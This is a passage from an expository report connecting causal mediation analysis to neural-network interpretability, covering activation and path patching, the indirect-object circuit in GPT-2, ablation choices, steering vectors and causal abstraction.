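Y(a, M(a′)) is 10 only for people who would master the trade with or without the course, because only they would have both mastery with the course and a certificate without it. Both models have independent errors and predict the same result for every experiment on the course, mastery and the certificate, but their pure direct effects differ.

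Pearl encountered this problem when he extended his definitions to path-specific effects, which are effects along any chosen set of paths. He noted that identification fails in a four-variable graph like this one, and left open which path-specific effects can be identified when errors are independent. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered that question in 2005 and called a variable like L a recanting witness. Under their criterion, as stated in *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), a variable is a recanting witness if an active path leads to it from the treatment and two paths lead from it to the outcome, one active and one inactive. The term compares L to a witness who changes her story, because L has to vary with the course on one path and stay unaffected by it on the other.

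An analyst can avoid the problem by treating mastery and the certificate together as the mediator, because no path then has to be both active and switched off at the same variable. In both models, the whole effect of 2 passes through the pair, but she can no longer tell how much of it the certificate contributes.

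## Intervening on the internal components of a neural network

Mediation analysis is hard to do on people because researchers can't observe the same person under both treatments and don't know the functions that produce that person's earnings. A researcher studying a trained neural network has neither problem. The functions are the network's code and weights, which she can read, and she can run the network on the same sentence as often as she likes.

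Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes such a network as a structural causal model. For a small network with two hidden layers, the equations are

H₁ = f₁(X)

H₂ = f₂(H₁)

Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. The input is the only background variable. Once the researcher has chosen an input and an intervention, nothing random remains, and every activation has one definite value. The mediation formula relied on independent errors, but this model has no errors at all.

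Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that Holland's fundamental problem does not arise in neural networks, so the researcher computes individual effects instead of inferring them from groups. Of Heckman and Pinto's three tasks, she no longer has to do identification, but she still has to define the effect she wants and estimate its average over many sentences.

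### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, treated the fundamental problem as a limit on experiments with people. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out how far this limit extends. They assume that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. For example, a patient who has taken a drug cannot go back to never having taken it, and even an antidote may leave her with a tolerance to it. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a combination of potential outcomes realisable if an experimenter could draw samples of it under this assumption.

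More combinations are realisable than the older literature supposed. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that software for issuing speeding tickets is biased against certain car colours. Colour may also affect speed, because other drivers react to it. The auditors can edit the footage so that a blue car looks red. The car's speed was a response to blue, while the software receives red, so they observe a nested outcome directly:

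Y(red, speed(blue)).

Raghavan and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomisation. The experimenter changes the value that some of a variable's direct effects receive, while the variable itself keeps its natural value. The method works here if the pixels carry all the information about colour that the software uses.

They also prove a general test. Suppose that, for every variable, an experimenter can separately set the value that each of its direct effects receives. She can then sample a combination of outcomes if and only if the outcomes do not require the same variable under two different conditions. The test gives these answers for the training examples.

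| Combination, for one applicant | Realisable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice to train, and her earnings if excluded | yes | A coin toss can overrule her after she announces her choice |
| Her earnings with training and without it | no | Earnings under two conditions |
| Her earnings with the course, but with the certificate she would have had without it, when mastery affects both | no | Mastery with the course and without it |

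A network violates the assumption behind the test because the researcher can run the same sentence through the same layer twice, giving the layer a different input each time. She can therefore compute all three rows, which matters most for the last, the case of the recanting witness. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that a transformer has this structure around every component, since the running vector feeds the component and also carries the same information past it. Computing the nested outcome in a network takes only two runs.

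Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. They argue in *Position* that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention are largely unverifiable without "controlled supervision". This is too strong for a change that a researcher specifies in activations, because she can make the change and rerun the prompt. They ask, for example, which change in activations would have led a model to refuse a harmful request that it complied with. She may have to search for a long time to find that change, but she can test each candidate directly. The objection does apply to claims about concepts, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful. To test that, she would first have to know which activations represent harm.

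### Patching in both directions

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The outcome is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", so it is positive when the model scores "Mary" higher.

The researcher also needs a sentence without the clue that John's repeated name provides. Wang and colleagues kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Researchers usually call the original sentence clean and the altered one corrupted. Every name is a single token, so each word has the same position in both sentences.

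To restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence, save the output of every attention head, and record the gap.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the gap between the same two names, Mary and John.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again. When the calculation reaches the chosen head at the final position, replace the head's output with the one from step 1, and let the later layers run as usual.
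4. Subtract the gap in step 2 from the gap in step 3.

To corrupt an activation in a clean run, she saves the head's output from the corrupted sentence, inserts it while the model processes the clean one, and subtracts the new gap from the clean gap.

In causal terms, the unit is one sentence frame with its clean and corrupted sets of names, as this network processes it. The treatment is the choice of names, a for the clean set and a′ for the corrupted one. The mediator, M, is the head's output. The gap values in the table are invented.

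| Run | Names in the sentence | Head's output | Potential outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | its own | Y(a) | 4 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | its own | Y(a′) | 0 |
| Restoring | corrupted | from the clean run | Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 |
| Corrupting | clean | from the corrupted run | Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 |

Restoring gives the pure indirect effect, 1 − 0 = 1, and corrupting gives the total indirect effect, 4 − 1 = 3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who set out this correspondence, report that corrupting is now the usual way to measure how much a component matters.

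A researcher can also use the rule of composition to check her code. If she overwrites the head's output in the clean run with the same value, the gap should stay at 4.

### The natural value stays on record

When a researcher overwrites a head's output, the head still computes its usual output from its inputs, and she can save that value before passing the replacement to later layers. Econometric fixing also leaves the original equation in place, whereas the do-operator would delete it. Asiaee describes patching in Pearl's terms, as a change to the network's equations, so the comparison with fixing is an interpretation. Raghavan and Bareinboim do draw the same distinction for experiments on people, where randomisation can either erase or preserve a person's natural choice.

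Keeping the natural value lets a researcher set a head's output to zero in every sentence, then average the effect only over sentences in which the head naturally attended to "Mary". This average corresponds to the effect of training on people who chose to train.

### What the researcher still has to choose

A researcher with complete access to a network must still choose which variables to study. She can treat single neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions in the running vector as the mediator, and each choice gives a different causal model of the same calculation. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A researcher's findings about a network likewise depend on which interventions she tries.

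She also has to choose the sentences over which to average. Asiaee defines a recovery score for each pair of sentences,

(patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap),

and limits it to values between 0 and 1. In the invented example, restoring the head recovers a quarter of the gap. The quantity of interest is the mean score over a stated population of sentences and a stated rule for choosing what to patch. Changing either one changes the question. Sampling error remains too. With the simplest formula Asiaee gives, a researcher needs 738 randomly drawn pairs to estimate the mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

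It is harder to say what an effect means, because a patch can put the network in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations made up of two numbers, which naturally always lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur naturally. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods produced activations outside the natural range.

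In Frisch's sense the network's functions are perfectly autonomous, since the weights stay the same whatever values a researcher inserts. But this guarantees only that the network will return an output, and the researcher may not notice that she is extrapolating. In the training programme, the analyst could tell because there were no records of untrained always-takers. Grant and colleagues consider a departure from ordinary activations harmless if later layers respond as they would have done without it. A departure can mislead if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses, particularly when the resulting output confirms the researcher's hypothesis.

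### Gender bias in GPT-2

The three studies that established these methods all used versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Vig and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the model transmit gender stereotypes about occupations. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". They then replaced "nurse" with "man".

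| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken when the prompt contained "man" instead. This is the pure indirect effect, which they called the natural indirect effect, following Pearl.

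The 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations made 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in the smallest standard GPT-2 and 0.12 in a network of the same size with random weights, so the bias came from training. The neurons with the strongest effects were in the occupation word's starting vector and in the first layer. This is to be expected, because the edit changes a single word and the whole change enters the network through that word's starting vector.

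The results for attention heads were more informative. The prompts were sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the outcome compared "was screaming" with "was caring" as continuations. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and transferred the attention weights to the original prompt. Transferring the weights of only 10 heads had as large an effect as transferring those of all 144. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The network with random weights showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which is partly why only 10 could match the total.

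### Factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a model retrieves a fact. They tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the subject's name by adding random noise to its starting vectors, rather than replacing it with another name. The noise was three times as large as the usual variation between such vectors. They then restored one activation at a time and recorded the probability of the correct answer.

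The noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but the effect at the subject's name was a new finding. Restoring only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only those of the attention heads recovered 1.6.

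A further experiment tested whether the restored vector affected the answer through the feed-forward blocks. The researchers restored the running vector at the subject's last token, but held the feed-forward blocks at that position to their outputs from the corrupted run. The restored vector could then affect the answer only by routes that avoided those blocks. In the lowest layers, restoring it no longer helped. In the higher layers, where most of the blocks had already contributed to the vector, it helped almost as much as before. Holding the attention heads in the same way did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues describe this as a way of probing path-specific effects. It is better evidence than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6, because it shows what happens when the proposed route is blocked.

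"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject. It tests this by editing the weights of one such block to insert a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Editing weights changes one of the network's functions, whereas patching changes only a value in a single run. On a standard set of 10,000 statements, the edited models gave the required answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary further training of a single layer scored 99.6% without any theory of where facts are stored, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence for the theory.

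### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour, not just single components, in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Over 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, the model favoured the indirect object 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. They proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one.

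Ordinary patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components respond to it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final output or one of the inputs to a later head. An example is the later head's query, a vector that it computes at the current position and compares with earlier positions to determine where it attends. Path patching takes four runs:

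1. Run the corrupted sentence and save the sender's output.
2. Run the clean sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run the clean sentence with the sender's output from step 1, while holding all other heads to their outputs from step 2. Save the query that the receiver would compute from these inputs.
4. Run the clean sentence once more, replace only the receiver's query with the saved one, and let everything else run. Compare the gap with the clean gap.

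Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route from sender to receiver through a third head. Routes through feed-forward blocks stay open and count as part of the direct effect. In step 4 the sender has its clean output again, so only the receiver reacts to the change.

Path patching resembles the edited traffic footage, in which the software received a new colour and the other drivers did not. It also resembles Heckman and Pinto's direct effect, in which only the outcome's equation receives the new treatment. Both parallels are this report's interpretation. Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis.

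Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the gap most. These heads attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. Two other heads lowered the gap. The researchers then used path patching to the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four paths, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Going back another step, they found heads that respond to the second "John" as a repetition.

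The four heads in layers 7 and 8 could direct attention away from John by passing on his name or the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences in which the name, the position or both indicated the wrong person.

| Information about the repeated name | Correct position | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
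| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Wrong name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are average gaps, and a negative one means the model favoured John. A wrong position alone was enough to reverse the answer, while a wrong name alone halved the gap. Choosing the second sentence carefully made it possible to test the two effects separately.

The final circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and the gap was still 87% of its original size. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The two gaps stayed similar when the researchers chose the heads at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the gaps differed by up to 3.09, so the circuit is incomplete. Part of the reason may be backup heads, which take over when the name movers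 are missing. They also left the feed-forward blocks in place without explaining them, although the model cannot do the task if all of those after the first layer are removed.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, repeating Mary's name too should cause more errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

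### Larger models

Researchers have since applied patching to larger models. In 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every attention head, in both directions, in several sizes of GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. These are open models from 2024 or earlier, far behind the leading systems of 2026, but the procedure was the same as for GPT-2 small. The researchers left out one task, predicting the last two digits of a year, for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 because those models do not produce the two digits as a single token.

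### What researchers borrow from each account

Researchers studying neural networks rely most on Pearl's definitions, often written in the notation of potential outcomes. They have little need for do-calculus itself, because its rules are for cases where the analyst cannot carry out the intervention.

| Account | What researchers borrow | How they use it in a network | What they no longer need |
|---|---|---|---|
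| Potential outcomes | Units, treatments, average effects and nested outcomes such as Y(a, M(a′)) | Vig and colleagues compare outputs for one sentence under two wordings | Ignorability and instruments, because the researcher sets the treatment herself |
| Structural functions | Autonomous functions and, by analogy, fixing and the replacement of a treatment in one equation | The weights stay the same while an activation changes, and path patching alters what one later component receives | Theories of choice to fill in unobserved outcomes |
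| Graphs and do-calculus | Structural causal models, interventions on variables, and direct, indirect and path-specific effects | Meng and colleagues close the routes through feed-forward blocks | The three rules for replacing interventions with observations |

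## Whether patching measures a component's importance

A patch gives an exact number for one component, one pair of sentences and one replacement value. Researchers often use this number to rank components by importance. But the attention head in the invented example had an effect of 1 when restored and 3 when corrupted, so it could rank high or low depending on the direction of the patch.

### Interaction with the rest of the network

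The missing 2 is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it (the running vector and the other heads in its layer). Vaidvanathan and colleagues worked out how large this interaction can be. Let z be the running vector just after the component adds its output, and Ψ(z) the outcome that the remaining layers compute from z. Changing the input from corrupted to clean moves the component's output by d_M and the rest of z by d_B.

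The total indirect effect is the change in Ψ when the component moves by d_M while the rest is clean, and the pure one is the change for the same move while the rest is corrupted. The two differ only if moving the rest by d_B changes how steeply Ψ responds to the component, so the interaction depends on a second derivative:

interaction = d_Mᵀ H d_B.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the values of z in the four runs. It follows that

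|interaction| ≤ ‖d_M‖ × ‖d_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram).

For example, suppose that z is a single number that starts at 0, that Ψ(z) = z², and that the clean input adds 1 to z through the component and 2 through the bypass. Corrupting the component lowers the outcome from 9 to 4, and restoring it raises the outcome from 0 to 1. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 5 − 1 = 4. It equals the product of the two contributions to z, 1 × 2, times the second derivative of z², which is 2.

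The interaction is therefore small when the two sentences produce similar activations. It is zero if the effects of the component and the bypass are additive, however different the sentences are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical.

| Task | Change in the corrupted sentence | Rank correlation |
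|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Later year | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names replace the original ones | 0.509 |

Some larger models had even lower correlations. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 with unrelated names, so the two rankings were only weakly related.

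Researchers often test their methods on small transformers compiled from a known program, because they can check the results against the program. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negligible interaction throughout 99 of 129 such transformers. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the running vector, so a patch affects only the operations that read that variable. A method that succeeds on these transformers may still fail on a trained model, where components interact more.

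### Backup heads and partners

Two simple cases show how each ranking can miss a component. Suppose a head's output, M, and the information that bypasses the head, B, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In one network, the outcome is the larger of M and B, so B is a backup for M. In the other, the outcome is the smaller of M and B, so M is useless without B.

| Outcome | Clean run | M corrupted | Corrupted run | M restored | Total indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
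|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = min(M, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both patterns occur in the indirect-object circuit. The strongest name mover ranks first of 144 heads by pure effect (2.58) but twelfth by total effect (0.29). Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect and between 15th and 128th by total effect. A researcher who only corrupted heads in clean runs could easily overlook these backup heads.

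When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the total effects of three of these four heads changed by less than 0.02, which suggests that those three do not take over when the name movers are missing. The effect of a different backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head matters less when the rest of the network has clean information, but it does not identify the component that makes the head redundant.

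Ranking by pure effects fails in the opposite way. Nine heads help the model detect that "John" occurs twice or pass this information on. All nine rank in the top 26 by total effect, but only one does by pure effect. That head has a total effect of 1.08 and a pure effect of 0.02. In a sentence with three unrelated names, no name repeats, so later heads cannot use a restored signal about repetition.

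If the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, this head also drops out of the top 26 by total effect. Both sentences then repeat a name, so comparing them hardly tests whether a head detects repetition. A component's importance therefore depends on the pair of sentences as well as the direction of the patch.

Scores for single components also do not predict the effect of ablating a group. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the gap by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by about 1.1 when the circuit had already been ablated, because those heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name.

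### "Removing" a component is several treatments

An ablation can replace a component's value with zero, a mean, a value from another input, or a constant chosen to do the least damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the last option with the others.

The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all sentences and 6 on the other half, and the network's error is the squared difference between the value later layers receive and the correct one. The intact network has zero error.

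| Replacement | Value inserted | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 |
| Value from a randomly drawn sentence | 4 or 6 | 2 |
| Value from a paired sentence of the other kind | 6 for 4, and 4 for 6 | 4 |
| Optimised constant | 5 | 1 |

The component tells later layers only which kind of sentence they are processing. Replacing its output with the mean removes that information. Replacing it with zero also removes the 5 that every sentence shares, and most of the error of 26 comes from this. (The optimised constant equals the mean here because the error is squared. In a network they generally differ.)

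"Removing the component", like "not being obese", therefore has several versions with different outcomes, which Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption rules out. The researcher can avoid this problem by specifying the replacement, but her result then applies only to that replacement.

The choice affects published conclusions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-examined the score for how well the indirect-object circuit works when everything outside it is ablated. The circuit scored lower when they used values from other sentences instead of means. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced whole components but not single connections. With means, the score rose as they averaged over more sentences. They conclude that researchers who had used a different method might have found a different circuit,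 and so a different algorithm.

Setting components to zero tends to be the most disruptive form of replacement. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needs more components to perform well when the rest are set to zero than when they are set to their means. Its explanation is that setting even an irrelevant component to zero can disturb later ones that matter, because they all read the same running vector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation but points out that there is no reason to regard zero as neutral. It repeats its main experiments with means, which is sensible because a conclusion that holds under both replacements depends less on either.

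### Activations that text does not produce

The mean can be a value that the component never outputs, like the 5 in the example, so later layers receive a value that no sentence would give them. Patching in values from real sentences can cause the same problem, as in the example of the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging single coordinates will eventually produce an unnatural activation unless the natural activations form a box with sides parallel to the axes.

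Some departures are harmless, depending on the claim being tested. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other has no effect on that layer. But the same change would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what the layer does with each activation separately.

One of their examples shows how a departure can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Four activations feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers A if their outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two typical sets of activations. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each B example's activations.

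| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patched examples give A, as the researcher expected, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural example. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in most contexts and an unexpected third answer in a narrow range of others, so a researcher who had not tested those contexts would miss the third answer.

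Their remedy applies to methods that search for a direction along which a patch has the intended effect. It adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a seven-billion-weight language model, a small penalty made patched activations more natural without reducing the patches' accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, the penalty cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. Directions that produced less divergence also tended to work better on new classes.

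The penalty cannot distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. Grant and colleagues also warn that making departures smaller does not guarantee that inactive pathways stay inactive.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

Instead of replacing a whole vector of activations, a researcher can replace only the part that lies along one direction. If h is the vector in the current run, s the same vector from another run, and v a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

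h + (s·v − h·v)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can seem to locate information where the network does not use it. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x.

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

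Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works as well as patching the third unit. The disconnected first unit has different values on the two inputs, and the patch activates the dormant second unit by transferring part of that difference to it.

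Makelov and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-2 small. To find a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, they optimized for patches that change the model's answer. The table shows how much of the gap between the names' scores each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Part patched | Gap removed | Answers switched |
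|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block in layer 8, all activations | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all of the block's activations does not move the answer towards the wrong name, but replacing them along a single direction removes nearly half of the gap between the two names' scores. Most of this effect depends on the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output by itself. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream hardly depends on such a part, and Makelov and colleagues treat that patch as a success.

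They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. An edit can therefore insert a new fact through a dormant pathway, even if the edited block never stored the old one. This is another reason successful edits are weak evidence about where a model stores facts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation can also have a disconnected part. Even the third unit's direction in the copying network has a disconnected part. When they remove it and repeat the patch from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the unit that carries the input.

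That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula above requires, the output is 5 again. But the suspect direction also gives 5 after the same steps, so the test cannot distinguish it from the good direction in this network, which has only one output. The block in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so a direction can fail the test there, and one did.

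Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the experiments. They interpret a 4.2% rate of switched answers as finding nothing, and note that they routinely see far higher rates, around 85% in one study. They also object that a patch can halve a gap without changing behaviour, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the gap in GPT-2 is much larger. The model usually favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and halving the gap reduces this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so three contributions of this size could together reverse it.

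In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on, and that a fair test needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues' search switched 70% of answers when applied to the running vector at layer 8 and 4% when applied to the feed-forward block. The groups disagree about whether a weak effect that appears only under a patch is a misleading result or a discovery about the network. For a researcher who wants to know how the model normally finds the name, the effect is misleading, because the block as a whole contributes almost nothing to the task.

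### Steering as an intervention

Steering is a patch that people use to control a model. The user adds a vector to the activations, often the average difference in activations between examples with and without some behaviour, and the model's answers shift towards that behaviour. This shift does not establish that the vector recreates the activation the model would produce by itself.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this inference in two models, Qwen and Llama. The examples they gave Qwen were verbs in the present and past tense, and those they gave Llama were English words and their Spanish translations. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and tried to restore the correct behaviour. As a reference, they used the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at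 the last position in every remaining layer.

| Change to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, reduced to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At their usual size, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The effect depended on having the right task in Llama but not in Qwen, where three other structured vectors of the same length worked at least as well.

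The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because inserting a correct activation into a corrupted run measures a pure effect, which can be zero for an activation that works only together with others. Still, the natural-sized steering vector also failed, so the full-sized one probably works in some other way. Shih and colleagues limit their conclusion to one task, one layer and the last position in each model.

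It can also be unclear what a steering vector represents. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters and reused the vectors. On these questions, the vectors favoured the old letter more than the intended meaning under all five new assignments. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length carried 96.3% of this effect. Results varied on other questions, and on a set about social norms the vectors favoured the intended meaning instead. Without reassigning the letters, an experimenter could not have told whether the vectors favoured a letter or its meaning.

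Even a steering vector that changes the intended behaviour usually changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models, using another language model as the judge. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

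Like taking up smoking to lower body mass index, adding a steering vector changes more than its target. To attribute the effect of a "conciseness" vector to conciseness, a researcher must assume that the vector affects the outcome in no other way (an exclusion assumption). Ong and colleagues' results make this assumption hard to defend without a test.

### The case for patching

These problems don't make a measured effect wrong. Anyone with the weights can repeat the patch on the same pair of sentences and get the same result. But that result alone doesn't show how important the head is in general.

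Patching also has an advantage over most studies of people, because a researcher can investigate nearly every doubt with another patch. She can measure the interaction by running the experiment in the other direction, and check whether the choice of replacement matters by trying a second one. She can also compare patched activations with natural ones, remove the disconnected part of a direction, and add other vectors of the same length as a control. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend treating interaction as a finding in its own right, as epidemiologists do when a drug's effect depends on age. A head with a large pure effect and a small total effect probably does something that the rest of the network can also do.

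These checks require a lot of computation for groups of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and far too many larger groups to test, so a researcher cannot rule out that a head with no measurable effect matters in some combination. She can be more confident about a positive result, especially if she predicts how the effect of a patch should change with what comes after the patched component.

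Shih and colleagues trained a language model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal representation of one part of the state but left the written text unchanged. Under two sets of rules, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result usually changed to match.

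A steering vector for the first set of rules produced the desired next state in 64% of new examples, almost as often as the successful edit. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations that the edit had changed. From the outputs alone, the two interventions would have appeared to do the same thing.

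## Whether interventions can show which algorithm a network runs

Shih and colleagues' edit to the stored state was convincing because they knew in advance what the model should write next. Causal abstraction uses this kind of test to define what it means for a network to run an algorithm. Ibeling and Icard used causal abstraction to relate coarse tables of potential outcomes to detailed ones.

A researcher writes the algorithm as a structural causal model with only a few variables and proposes a map from the network's activations to those variables. She can then intervene on the network and map the resulting activations to the model's variables, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the model. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if both methods always give the same result.

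### A network that adds three digits

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. It might compute the partial sum S = a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the correct total for all 1,000 inputs, so the outputs alone cannot show which one the network runs.

The researcher thinks that a certain activation, h, holds S. She picks two inputs, a base and a source.

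| Input | a | b | c | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source | 7 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

She runs the network on the base, replaces h with its value from the source, and then runs the later layers. In the simple model, the same change sets S to 8 and leaves c at 4, so the total should be 12. If h played a different role, the output would be different.

| What h holds | Output after the swap |
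|---|---|
| a + b | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| a alone | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| nothing that affects the output | 9 |

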